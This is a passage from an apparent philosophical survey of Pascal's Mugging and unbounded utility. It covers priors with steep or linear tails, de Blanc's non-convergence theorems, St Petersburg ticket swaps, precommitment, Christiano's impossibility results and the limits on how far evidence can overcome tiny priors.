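The bound does not protect Ben. Each power of ten adds 10⁻⁴ lives to his expectation, so the total is infinite even though no single threat looks serious. Clara's total is also infinite, and Peter de Blanc's theorems show similar problems for a broad class of complexity priors.

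### Baumann's reply to Bostrom

Bostrom's Pascal gave one probability for any promise the mugger might make. Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), published in the same issue of *Analysis* as the dialogue, compares this to some simple games. In one, two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody would want to go first. In another, you name n, your opponent names m, and he wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1, which again means he wins by naming the higher number. Pascal goes first when he states his probability of one in ten quadrillion, and the mugger then names a bigger number.

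Baumann thinks it is wildly implausible to assign the same probability to the mugger keeping his promise no matter how much he promises. The more the mugger promises, the less likely Pascal should think he is to deliver. Baumann notes that Pascal reasons this way about the 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects this solution. The mugger would use the same magic to produce any amount of happiness, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the magic is real, not on the amount. A commenter asks us to suppose there is one chance in 10³⁰ that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, and that he then promises an easy card trick. We would think he could probably do it, so the commenter concludes that what he promises clearly matters. The author replies that this example only works because card tricks don't need magic.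 A trick done by magic would be as improbable as anything else he did that way.

The author is right about the card trick, and this causes a serious problem for Baumann's solution. Let q be the probability that the mugger has unlimited powers and keeps every promise. Then the probability that he keeps this promise is at least q, however much he offers, so he only has to offer more than 1/q days. The rule that probabilities must add up to one doesn't help, because these possibilities don't exclude each other; someone who can provide 10¹⁰⁰ happy days can also provide a million.

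Pascal could escape by setting q to zero, or by lowering q when he hears the offer, treating its size as evidence of lying. If the mugger raises his offer from 10¹⁸ days to 10²⁴, q must fall by a factor of a million just to keep the expected reward the same. If q fell with the square root of the offer, it would shrink only by a factor of a thousand, and the mugger would gain by raising his offer. It makes sense that extravagant promises come mostly from liars, but we know too little about what real magicians would promise to say how fast q should fall.

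### Branwen's case for a linear prior

The writer Gwern Branwen agrees with Baumann that Pascal shouldn't give a probability before hearing the offer. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen (2009) argues that there are infinitely many possible offers, and that infinitely many non-zero probabilities would add up to either one or infinity. In fact, they can add up to much less than one. For example, half of 10⁻¹⁶, plus a quarter of it, plus an eighth and so on adds up to 10⁻¹⁶. But you can't give infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities the same non-zero minimum probability.

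Branwen recommends a linear prior like Ben's, in which the probability falls in exact proportion as the offer grows. The leverage penalty gives the same rate for a different reason, based on how many people could be in your position. Branwen argues that if the probability fell faster or slower than this, the mugger could exploit it.

If the probability falls more slowly than the offer grows, the mugger can keep adding a few more exponents to his offer after each refusal until the agent accepts.

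If the agent's prior probability falls faster than the promised reward grows, the mugger can split the offer. He asks for a penny in exchange for a small reward, and does so 2,000 times, instead of asking for $20 in exchange for one huge reward. The agent finds each small promise believable, so it ends up handing over the $20 it refused to give all at once.

A linear prior avoids both problems, because the size of the offer cancels out. The agent either accepts offers of every size or refuses them all, depending on whether a constant makes them worth slightly more than the price (at 1.1, for example) or slightly less (at 0.9). Branwen says that an agent whose constant starts too high will learn, because each broken promise lowers the constant until it reaches 1, so the total losses are finite. A mugger who really has powers can raise the constant by offering some proof.

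The escalation argument is sound, but the splitting argument seems weaker. If people keep small promises more often than large ones, you can lend someone a penny and refuse to lend them $20 without contradiction. If the mugger announces that he will ask for a penny 2,000 times and pay tomorrow, the agent should judge the series as one deal and ask how likely he is to pay 2,000 rewards. Splitting the request only works on an agent that considers each penny separately.

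The claim about learning depends on whether the same mugger returns. If he does so after breaking his word, Pascal has strong evidence about him. But Russell's gang can send a stranger every night, and Pascal already expects strangers to break their promises, so each broken promise barely changes his estimate of how many muggers are honest. If that estimate is as firm as if he had already watched 10¹⁶ muggers and seen one deliver, it would take another 10¹⁵ broken promises to bring his constant from 1.1 down to 1. His losses are finite, but he will run out of money before they end.

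Branwen also looks for a reason to use 1/N that doesn't depend on how well it works. 3↑↑↑↑3 is short in our notation but would be very long in some others, and Branwen suggests that its average length over all languages may be 3↑↑↑↑3 itself. Branwen presents this as an intuition and asks for someone to work it out formally. One problem is that any general programming language can run a translator for our notation, so its description of the number need only be longer than ours by the length of the translator. The average could be 3↑↑↑↑3 only if languages with unimaginably long translators were weighted heavily. Another problem is that a description of N bits would make the prior 2⁻ᴺ, which falls far faster than 1/N. The argument would then lead to the kind of prior that Branwen says a mugger can exploit by splitting.

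### Is the tail chosen to get the right answer?

Branwen thinks that choosing a prior by its results is unavoidable. A mugger could be running any program at all, and there is no general method for working out what an arbitrary program will do, so every agent's prior will be wrong somewhere and we can only decide which mistakes to accept. But many people would find this suspicious, because we normally work out what is true and then decide what to do, and choosing a steep tail to avoid paying the mugger looks like motivated reasoning.

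*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the EA Forum, takes this objection seriously but still defends the steep tail. "Dogmatic" is the usual name for priors that make it very improbable that your actions have huge effects. The post points out that such a prior doesn't reject every long shot. Voting can still be worthwhile when there is roughly a one-in-N chance of deciding an election that affects N people, because we have positive reasons to believe in that chance. The prior only blocks the argument that because an effect is possible, you can't give it too small a probability and should therefore act on it.

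One way to answer the charge of motivated reasoning is to derive the tail from experience. The post discusses an attempt by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He supposes that life has taught you that the value of your actions follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An action worth 1,000 would then have a probability with more than 217,000 zeros after the decimal point. The post's author doubts that everyday decisions can tell us so much about sorcerers, and a simple calculation supports this doubt. If you added to the bell curve a one-in-a-thousand chance that values come from a distribution whose tail falls as 1/x², you would hardly notice the difference in ordinary life, but the probability of an effect that large would rise to about one in a billion. Ordinary experience therefore tells us little about the far end of the curve,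 where the mugger's claim lies.

The author's preferred answer compares the prior's steep tail to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally probable, the next toss is still fifty-fifty for you. You can learn from the first 99 tosses only if you already thought some sequences were more probable than others. We can't justify that assumption from experience without circular reasoning, but we accept it because we couldn't get by without it. The author suggests that we could accept a steep-tailed prior on similar grounds, because it lets us make sensible decisions.

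The post's author justifies Occam's razor only by its usefulness, and a commenter objects to the comparison because plenty of other assumptions would also let us learn. You could favour simple explanations everywhere except for one complicated hypothesis you like, and you would still learn from the coin. Usefulness therefore gives no reason to choose Occam's razor over similar assumptions, and the author admits to having no good reply. A further difficulty is that we don't need a steep tail to refuse the mugger, whereas we couldn't learn anything without some assumption like Occam's razor. We could, for example, put an upper limit on utility or ignore very small probabilities.

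## What if the prior gives no finite expected utility?

Planning with the prior and deciding with the posterior are sure to lead to the same choice only if expected utilities are finite. Ben and Clara don't meet this condition, because the expected number of lives at stake is infinite for both of them before any mugger speaks.

Infinite expectations make it hard to choose between options. If Pascal expects infinitely many happy days whether or not he hands over his wallet, losing the wallet doesn't change the total. If he also fears unlimited punishments, the total may be undefined. For example, if he alternately adds a gain of one day and a loss of one day, the running total switches between one and zero forever.

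### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that priors like Solomonoff's have the same problem as Clara's. His agent feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. It has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has two conditions:

- The agent gives a non-zero probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, where a function is computable if some program can work it out. A program must also be able to calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities.
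- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its size never falls below some computable function that is also unbounded.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of trying the new input doesn't converge, which means that the sum never settles on a finite value.

The proof uses an ordered list of every computer program. B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when given the new input, leaving out programs that never stop. B is similar to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that a program of a given size can do before stopping.

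B grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it. For any computable function f, you can write a program that finds its own place in the list, computes f at that place and outputs the result. B at that place is at least as large as this output, so f is not above B there. De Blanc shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

He then turns the programs into hypotheses about the environment. Each hypothesis reproduces all the results so far, and for the new input it gives a result whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. Because the hypotheses are built mechanically, a computer can calculate a minimum probability for each of them. One divided by that minimum is therefore a computable function, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, there is a hypothesis whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1, so the sum for expected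 utility has infinitely many terms of at least that size and can't converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and chooses between policies. Its utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. Suppose that for any level of utility, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much. Then every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If the same is also true of losses, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Such an agent can't use expected utility to choose between paying every mugger and paying none.

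More evidence doesn't solve the problem. The hypotheses in the proof fit everything the agent has seen, so each of them gives those observations a probability of 1. Conditionalisation divides a hypothesis's prior probability by the prior probability of the observations, which is never more than 1, so none of these hypotheses becomes less probable. Suppose Pascal has met a thousand muggers and all of them broke their promises. There is still a computable world in which this happens and the next mugger delivers an enormous reward. Evidence would help only if it were less and less probable on hypotheses with larger rewards, with the probability falling fast enough to offset the growth of B.

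De Blanc suggests four ways out:

- Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, as it does for people who care about their families and not just about how their families appear to them. The theorem would no longer apply, though he thinks a more general version might.
- Utility could be uncomputable. An agent might value a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that, with the prior de Blanc uses as an example, expected utilities are finite.
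- The prior could leave out some computable environments. No evidence could then convince the agent that it was in one of them.
- Utility could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest answer.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a time horizon or a discounting scheme among the core assumptions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior. If the reward at each step is bounded, either one can keep the total reward finite.

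Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow AIXI to have any continuous utility function, meaning one where a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. They prove that a best policy exists. For a large class of these functions, they also find that a best policy remains best as observations arrive, except in cases with probability zero.

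But continuity also makes the utility function bounded. There are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so if utility were unbounded, you could keep choosing a next step after which it was still unbounded across the possible continuations. Those steps would form a single history, and no beginning of that history, however long, would fix utility to within a finite margin, which contradicts continuity.

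Even with a bounded utility function, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can claim a reward once and receives 1 − 1/t if it claims at step t. Claiming one step later always gives a larger reward, but an agent that never claims gets nothing.

### Swapping a St Petersburg ticket

De Blanc's agent can't decide what to do using either its prior or its posterior. In the St Petersburg game, deciding by the prior and deciding by the posterior can lead to opposite choices. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first flip and $4 if it happens on the second, and the prize doubles with each further flip. Each possible flip adds one dollar to the expected prize, since ½ × 2 = 1, ¼ × 4 = 1 and so on. The expected prize is infinite, although the actual prize is always finite.

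Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns ticket A for this game. A man who owns ticket B, for the same game with a different coin, is coming to see her. He will tell her what ticket A has won and then offer to swap tickets if she pays him $100. She can pay $50 to avoid the meeting.

Suppose ticket A has won $16. Swapping would cost Lin $116, including the prize she gives up. If ticket B could only pay out on the first 117 flips, its expected prize would be $117, and the real ticket is better than that. So she swaps, even though she has only a 1 in 64 chance of coming out ahead, since ticket B's first six flips must all be tails. If ticket A had won $1,048,576, she would still swap, with about one chance in a million of coming out ahead. Like Pascal in the alley, she gives up something certain for a tiny chance of something much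 bigger.

| Lin's plan | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Meet him and keep her ticket | A |
| Pay to avoid him | A − $50 |
| Meet him and swap | B − $100 |

Before the meeting, the two tickets are equally good, because they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Swapping therefore looks like a waste of $100, and the best plan is to keep ticket A. But Lin knows she will want to swap once she learns what ticket A has won, whatever the prize is. If she can't stop herself, her best option is to pay $50 to avoid finding out, which leaves her $50 worse off than if she had gone to the meeting and kept her ticket.

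The earlier algebra no longer shows that planning and acting agree. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the value of keeping the ticket and an infinite amount to the value of swapping it. Swapping is better for every prize, but both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't rank swapping above keeping.

Russell and Isaacs say that Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose you list the things you might learn, and the list may be infinite. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another whichever thing you learn, and better in at least one case, you should prefer it before you learn anything. Lin prefers ticket B if she learns what ticket A has won, and ticket A if she learns what ticket B has won, so by this principle each ticket would have to be better than the other.

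The conflict arises only when there are infinitely many possible results. Suppose Lin learns only whether ticket A has won more than $1,024. If it has, she keeps it, because its possible prizes are now 1,024 times as large as they were. If it hasn't, she swaps, so her choice now depends on what she learns. Russell and Isaacs reply that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. For example, you don't have a finite list of everything you might see when you look out of a window.

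### Can binding yourself to a plan help?

The conflict can arise even when every expected gain is finite at the moment of choice. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a game with two tickets, each worth a power of two in dollars. A $1 ticket is always paired with a $2 ticket. If a ticket is worth more than $1, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much.

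You hear what ticket A is worth and can pay one cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. If A is worth $4, B is worth about $4.57 on average, so you pay. You then forget what A was worth, hear what B is worth, and can pay one cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. If B is worth $8, A is worth about $9.14 on average, so you pay again. The two payments you receive cancel out, so you have lost two cents.

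Arntzenius and colleagues say that you should make an unbreakable commitment in advance to refuse both times, if you can. An ordinary intention doesn't help, because when you hear what B is worth, you again expect to gain by paying. They don't think someone who can't commit is irrational, because each choice was reasonable and, in their view, there is no separate standard of rationality for the whole sequence.

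Under the earlier assumptions, binding himself made no difference to Pascal. With this remedy, the commitment works by making you refuse an offer that you would accept based on your posterior.

The prior gives only limited help in choosing what to commit to. Refusing twice is certain to be two cents better than paying twice. But the expected difference between refusing twice and paying only the first time is undefined, because averaging over the possible values of A gives an infinite gain from paying, while averaging over the possible values of B gives an infinite loss.

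Sometimes there is no best commitment. In another of their puzzles, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of apple, and God expels her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each extra piece is worth having, so a larger finite number would always be better than the one she commits to. Her commitment also has to be very reliable. If there were an independent one-in-ten-million chance of her taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

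Committing to a whole pattern of choices also protects you from a series of bets that Vann McGee devised against people with unbounded utility. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays you $3 if tails comes on the first flip and costs you $1 if it never comes. The second costs you $4 if tails comes on the first flip and pays $9 if it comes on the second. The third costs you $10 if tails comes on the second flip and pays $21 if it comes on the third, and the series continues in this way.

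Each bet has a positive expected value, but if you take all of them, you are certain to lose $1. If the first tails is on the second flip, for example, you win $9 and lose $10. The first ten bets together have an expected value of nearly $2, because they include a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069. Adding more bets brings the expected value closer to $2, but taking all of them makes it a loss of $1. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that you should judge the bets you take as a whole, and that you don't have to take every bet that looks good by itself.

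Russell and Isaacs don't think this kind of answer excuses Lin. We can't blame Eve for choosing a plan she could have improved on, because she has no best plan. Lin does have a good plan, which is to keep her ticket, but her own preferences stop her from following it. Russell and Isaacs say that sticking to a plan after it starts to look bad amounts to "giving up", because decision theory would then guide only your choice of plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also rejects the defence. He argues that excusing a decision rule whenever it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory.

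### Christiano's impossibility results

In *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shows that the problem doesn't depend on making choices in sequence. He assumes only that the agent prefers some lotteries to others, not that it has a utility function.

Suppose a lottery's possible prizes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 happy days and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If you replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up, 1 day becomes an even chance of 3 days or nothing, for example. Each replacement is an improvement if you value days equally. But together they leave the lottery unchanged, because the probability of getting nothing is still ½, the probability of 1 day is still ¼, and the same is true of every other prize.

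So no one can consistently accept all three of these principles:

- You never prefer one lottery to another while also preferring the second to the first.
- There is an infinite series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
- If you improve every part of a lottery, you improve the lottery. Christiano calls this principle Dominance, and it applies even when the lottery has infinitely many parts.

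If there are unlimited losses as well as gains, even a weaker version of Dominance leads to a contradiction. It requires only that if every part of a lottery is better than some fixed outcome, the whole lottery is too, and likewise for worse. Suppose the outcomes are +1, −3, +9, −27 days and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to the expected total are then +½, −¾, +9/8, −27/16 and so on. If you group them in pairs from the beginning, the first two pairs come to −¼ and −9/16, and every later pair is also negative, so the lottery is worse than no change. If you leave the first outcome by itself and pair the rest, every group is positive, so the same lottery is also better than no change.

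In a third version, Christiano makes the gains and losses cancel exactly. He replaces Dominance with the principle that if you are indifferent between an outcome and every part of a lottery, you should be indifferent between that outcome and the whole lottery. This principle also leads to a contradiction when combined with a few standard assumptions about preferences.

In *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, MichaelStJules (2022) replies to Christiano's St Petersburg examples. He suggests that the money pumps may only show a need for commitment, and compares them to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take you out of the desert only if he expects you to pay him once you are safe. You want to be the kind of person who pays, even though you would rather keep the money once you reach town. If we don't reject a decision theory for needing commitments there, we shouldn't reject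 unbounded utility for needing them in the St Petersburg game. He still prefers bounded utility, because commitments are messy and risky and he isn't sure they work in every case.

The comparison helps a resolute planner somewhat. If Lin sticks to her plan to keep ticket A, nobody can take her money by offering her a swap. But the hitchhiker's commitment is valuable because the driver tries to predict what he will do. Nobody is predicting Lin's choice, so commitment only protects her from her own later preferences. Commitment also doesn't answer Christiano's proofs, because a resolute planner still has to decide which plan is best, and the proofs apply to that single choice.

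### What does each side have to give up?

Someone who keeps unbounded utility can give up Dominance. According to Christiano, the drawback is that someone who treats all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable won't care about getting an extra dollar in every possible world. One commenter on his post doesn't see why that is a problem for someone who already expects infinite money.

Another commenter suggests relying on stochastic dominance instead. Under this rule, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Lin's plan to keep her ticket is therefore better than her plan to swap. But the rule doesn't rank Pascal's options with the mugger, because paying gives him a higher chance of an enormous reward and a lower chance of still having his wallet.

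People who reject unbounded utility have to rule out preferences that seem reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, provided the extra life was long enough. If his utility were bounded, some chances would be too small to be worth a dollar no matter how many years he could gain.

Russell and Isaacs show that you can avoid Lin's problem without giving up infinite value. They imagine Maggie, who thinks visiting the aquarium is infinitely better than visiting the park. She prefers whichever option gives her the better chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences don't lead to Lin's reversals, because there is no endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the last.

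You can also keep unbounded utility by restricting the lotteries you consider. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for rational preference allow unbounded utility. Problems arise only if expected utility also has to rank every lottery with infinitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a change to Leonard Savage's axioms, another well-known set, that would allow unbounded utility there too.

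Christiano doubts that you can preserve unbounded utility by restricting yourself to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Each of your decisions might have only finitely many outcomes, but your parents' choices affected how you would behave in every decision you could ever face. If there are infinitely many such decisions, your parents faced a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. He thinks someone committed to unbounded utility should consider no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

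A less drastic option is to allow infinitely many outcomes but make the extreme ones so improbable that the expected number of lives is finite, as in Anna's prior. Her plans and her later choices then still agree. But any non-zero probability that someone will offer her a real St Petersburg game, with lives as prizes, would make her expectation infinite, so she has to give that offer a probability of zero.

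A commenter on Christiano's post explains that Solomonoff's prior can't rule out the St Petersburg game, because a short program can pick a level of utility at random, with the St Petersburg probabilities, and then search for an outcome at least that good. Anna can choose a different prior that gives the game probability zero, but she must then stay certain that the offer is fake whatever she sees, because conditionalisation never raises a probability from zero.

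## Can a prior be so low that no evidence should change the response?

Conditionalisation can't raise a probability from zero, but it can raise any other probability, however small, if the evidence is strong enough. But in practice, a mugger can show you only a limited amount of evidence, and you have only a lifetime to examine it, so a low enough prior might have the same effect as a prior of zero. Most muggers offer only their word, so their cases don't test whether stronger evidence could overcome such a low prior.

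### How much is the mugger's word worth?

Pascal has to compare two probabilities. Let a be the probability that he gets the reward if he pays, and b the probability that he gets the same reward if he refuses. If the reward is U happy days and the wallet is worth one, paying has an expected gain of

(a − b) × U − 1

Bostrom's dialogue leaves b out, which amounts to setting it to zero. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that b is just as large as a. In their continuation of the dialogue, a mysterious stranger asks what might happen if Pascal turned down an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss. One of the mugger's friends might then give him the same reward precisely because he had said no. Both possibilities sound absurd, but Pascal can't see why the friend's reward should be any less likely than the mugger's. Hiller and Hasan model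 this argument on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, that there might also be a god who rewards people for not wagering.

On Hiller and Hasan's view, the mugger tricks Pascal by directing his attention. The mugger describes one remote possibility in which paying helps, and Pascal includes it in his calculation. Pascal leaves out the equally remote possibilities in which refusing helps, because nobody has mentioned them. Hiller and Hasan want him to count those too, rather than ignore small probabilities, and they think the two sides will then cancel as far as he can tell.

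The two sides would have to cancel almost exactly for Pascal to be right to refuse. If a is 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, Pascal should pay unless b is at least 99% of a. To justify refusing an offer of 10³⁰ days, b could fall short of a by at most one part in 10¹⁴, and for 10¹⁰⁰ days, by at most one part in 10⁸⁴. Yudkowsky (2013) had already rejected this kind of answer for that reason in *Pascal's Muggle*. Even if saving people and killing them had exactly the same probability before the mugger spoke, he would not be exactly as likely to say "save" in both cases.

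Hiller and Hasan reply in a footnote that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim to have powers. Someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little need to take a wallet, so a man without powers is more likely to make the offer. If they are right, our invented numbers were wrong to make magicians much more likely than ordinary strangers to make it.

This is plausible, but it doesn't restore the balance. Suppose that before the offer, Pascal gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to meeting a magician who rewards payment (a) and the same to meeting one who rewards refusal (b). One in a million of the magicians who reward payment would make this offer, as would one in ten million of those who reward refusal and one in a hundred thousand ordinary strangers. Hearing the offer makes both sorts of magician less probable, as Hiller and Hasan say it should. But a falls to 10⁻¹⁷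 while b falls to 10⁻¹⁸, so for 10¹⁸ days, the expected gain from paying is now 9 − 1 = 8 days. The offer can therefore make magic less likely and still favour paying, as long as magicians tend to mean what they say.

Hiller and Hasan could answer that Pascal has no reason to think the strange possibilities add up to more on one side than the other. But that doesn't show that the two totals are equal, and with 10¹⁰⁰ days at stake, Pascal needs them to be equal.

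The argument has even less force when the threat comes with some real evidence. A robber with a knife might stab only the people who hand over their wallets, but nobody thinks this possibility cancels the usual reason for handing over the wallet, because we know how robbers behave. Hiller and Hasan accept this kind of exception. In their example, a mugger tells Pascal that he might knock him out in ten seconds, or a quadrillionth of a second after that, or a quadrillionth later still. Each possibility is extremely unlikely, but Pascal is right to step back, because moving away makes all of them less likely and no opposing possibility offsets this. They treat the small climate risk from driving a car in the same way. In their view, the possibilities that cancel are those that grandly violate the causal order as we know it.

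Suppose Pascal watches the mugger give a day of bliss to each of ten passers-by who pay him, and nothing to ten who refuse. The mugger is still violating the causal order, but Pascal now has evidence that he rewards only those who pay. The many-muggers argument works best against a claim with no evidence behind it, and even then it assumes a balance that we have no reason to expect.

### When the sky opens

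*Pascal's Muggle* describes a case in which you get much better evidence than this and still won't believe it. The mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. You refuse because you think the probability that you could do so much good is about one in a googolplex. Your prior may have a leverage penalty, which makes a hypothesis less probable in proportion to the number of people it says you alone can affect.

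The mugger's shabby clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. You refuse again. He offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, but you say that wouldn't be enough either. You are willing to believe that he runs the simulation you live in, but not that he will save a googolplex of people.

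Measuring evidence in bits shows why you are stuck. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so 20 bits is a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. Raising a hypothesis with a small prior probability p to even odds takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain receives roughly a megabit of visual information per second. The table shows how long the required evidence would take to arrive at that rate if every bit supported the mugger's claim.

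| Prior probability | Bits needed for even odds | Time at a megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20 | 0.00002 seconds |
| 10⁻²¹ (Pascal's honest magician) | 70 | 0.00007 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁷ years |

Yudkowsky's rough prior for being one of the hundred billion humans on whom 10⁸⁰ future lives might depend is 10⁻⁶⁸. He thinks you can easily get enough evidence to overcome it by looking around the room, so claims about the universe we can see don't have priors too low to overcome. If a googolplex of lives were at stake, the prior would be so much lower that no one could gather enough evidence in a lifetime.

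A few days later in the story, you are back at your job in a physics institute. A colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. You work out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. We would then be able to affect a googolplex of people, so you tell her the equations must be wrong. Most readers will find this harder to accept than your refusal to pay the mugger, since nobody is asking you for money and the data are sound.

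### You can pay without believing

Someone who can never believe the mugger may still pay him. Yudkowsky worked this out for a person whose prior probability of saving N lives is about 1/N. He guesses that the display in the sky has a likelihood ratio of at least a billion, because when you woke up that morning you would have put the chance of seeing it below one in a billion. A ratio of a billion would raise the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/N to a billion divided by N. For a number like 3↑↑↑3, that is still far too small for you to believe him. But multiplying it by N lives gives a billion lives saved in expectation, so you hand over the five dollars even though you think he is almost certainly lying.

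So the effect of evidence on your response depends on more than the size of the prior. In the earlier notation, π(N) is the prior probability of a genuine threat or offer involving N lives, and c is the number of lives your money would save elsewhere. If no evidence could have a likelihood ratio above some ceiling, Lmax, then nothing the mugger does can make you pay when

Lmax × π(N) × N < c

Ben's prior falls as 1/N, so a display that favors the claim by a billion to one always persuades him, however large the claim. Anna's prior is 10⁻¹⁰ for a million lives and falls as 1/N² above that, so it equals 100/N². If evidence can favor the claim by at most a billion to one, the left-hand side is at most 10¹¹/N. Her five dollars could save a thousandth of a life elsewhere, so no evidence will make her pay to protect more than 10¹⁴ people, though strong enough evidence can still persuade her when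 the number is smaller.

Yudkowsky prefers Ben's behaviour to that of the person who refuses whatever happens, because Ben at least reacts to the hole in the sky. But Yudkowsky finds Ben's reasoning suspicious, and it makes him nervous that someone would pay while claiming to be nearly certain that paying will do no good.

### Why the evidence has a ceiling

The likelihood ratio is limited because evidence can be fake. Let h be the probability that you would have the same experience if the mugger had no powers, because of a dream, a drug, a hidden projector or a breakdown. The likelihood ratio can't be more than 1/h. If there is one chance in a billion that you would see the sky open even if he had no powers, then seeing it can multiply the odds that he has them by at most a billion.

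Yudkowsky estimates that the evidence anyone could gather in a century is at most 10^(10²⁶) to one, assuming a megabit per second and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance that any given bit is wrong. These assumptions give a much lower limit. A century at that rate is about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, each counting for at most a trillion to one, so the total is at most about 10^(4 × 10¹⁶) to one. Both limits are far below a googolplex to one.

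Mistakes also tend to occur together, so the real ceiling is far lower. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the effect on eyewitness evidence. They used experiments in which witnesses to a staged crime picked the culprit from a line-up 52% of the time, and estimated that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If the witnesses are independent, each additional identification makes guilt more probable. But suppose one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If you start at even odds, the probability of guilt reaches about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls, because a long run of agreement suggests that the line-up is biased. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, guilt is less probable after ten unanimous identifications than after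 three.

The same thing can happen to a mugger who performs one wonder after another. Suppose the prior probability that he is an honest magician is 10⁻²¹, and that an honest magician's wonders each succeed 90% of the time. An ordinary trickster succeeds one time in a thousand. The prior probability that you are hallucinating is one in a million, and if you are, each wonder will seem to succeed 90% of the time.

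| Wonders in a row | Probability of a hallucination | Probability of an honest magician |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²¹ |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 3 | 0.999 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 | almost 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Suppose you witness 100 wonders. The first three persuade you that you are hallucinating, and the other 97 add no further evidence. Similarly, Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says that if he saw a coin land heads fifty times in a row, he would be more worried about his sanity, or a glitch in the simulation, than excited about his winnings.

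This ceiling is permanent only if hallucinations and real magic would look exactly the same. Gunn and colleagues found that if a faulty test still responds slightly differently to the two possibilities, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again. For example, if a real magician never failed while a hallucinated one failed 10% of the time, about 330 wonders in a row would take Pascal from a prior of 10⁻²¹ to an even bet that the magic was real. Starting from a prior of one in a googolplex, he would need about 2 × 10¹⁰¹ wonders, far more than he could ever see.

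### The argument from hypothetical updates

Suppose you refuse to pay because you think the probability that the mugger can save a googolplex of lives is less than one in a googolplex. He then pulls you through a portal, you spend several days travelling between dimensions with him, and everything happens just as he said it would. If you would eventually believe him, your probability can't have been that low to begin with.

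Let H be the mugger's story, e the whole adventure, and R some rival explanation on which none of it is real. If you would end up thinking H at least as probable as R, and you would get there by conditionalisation, then

P(H) × P(e | H) ≥ P(R) × P(e | R)

P(e | H) can't be more than 1, so your prior for H must be at least P(R) × P(e | R).

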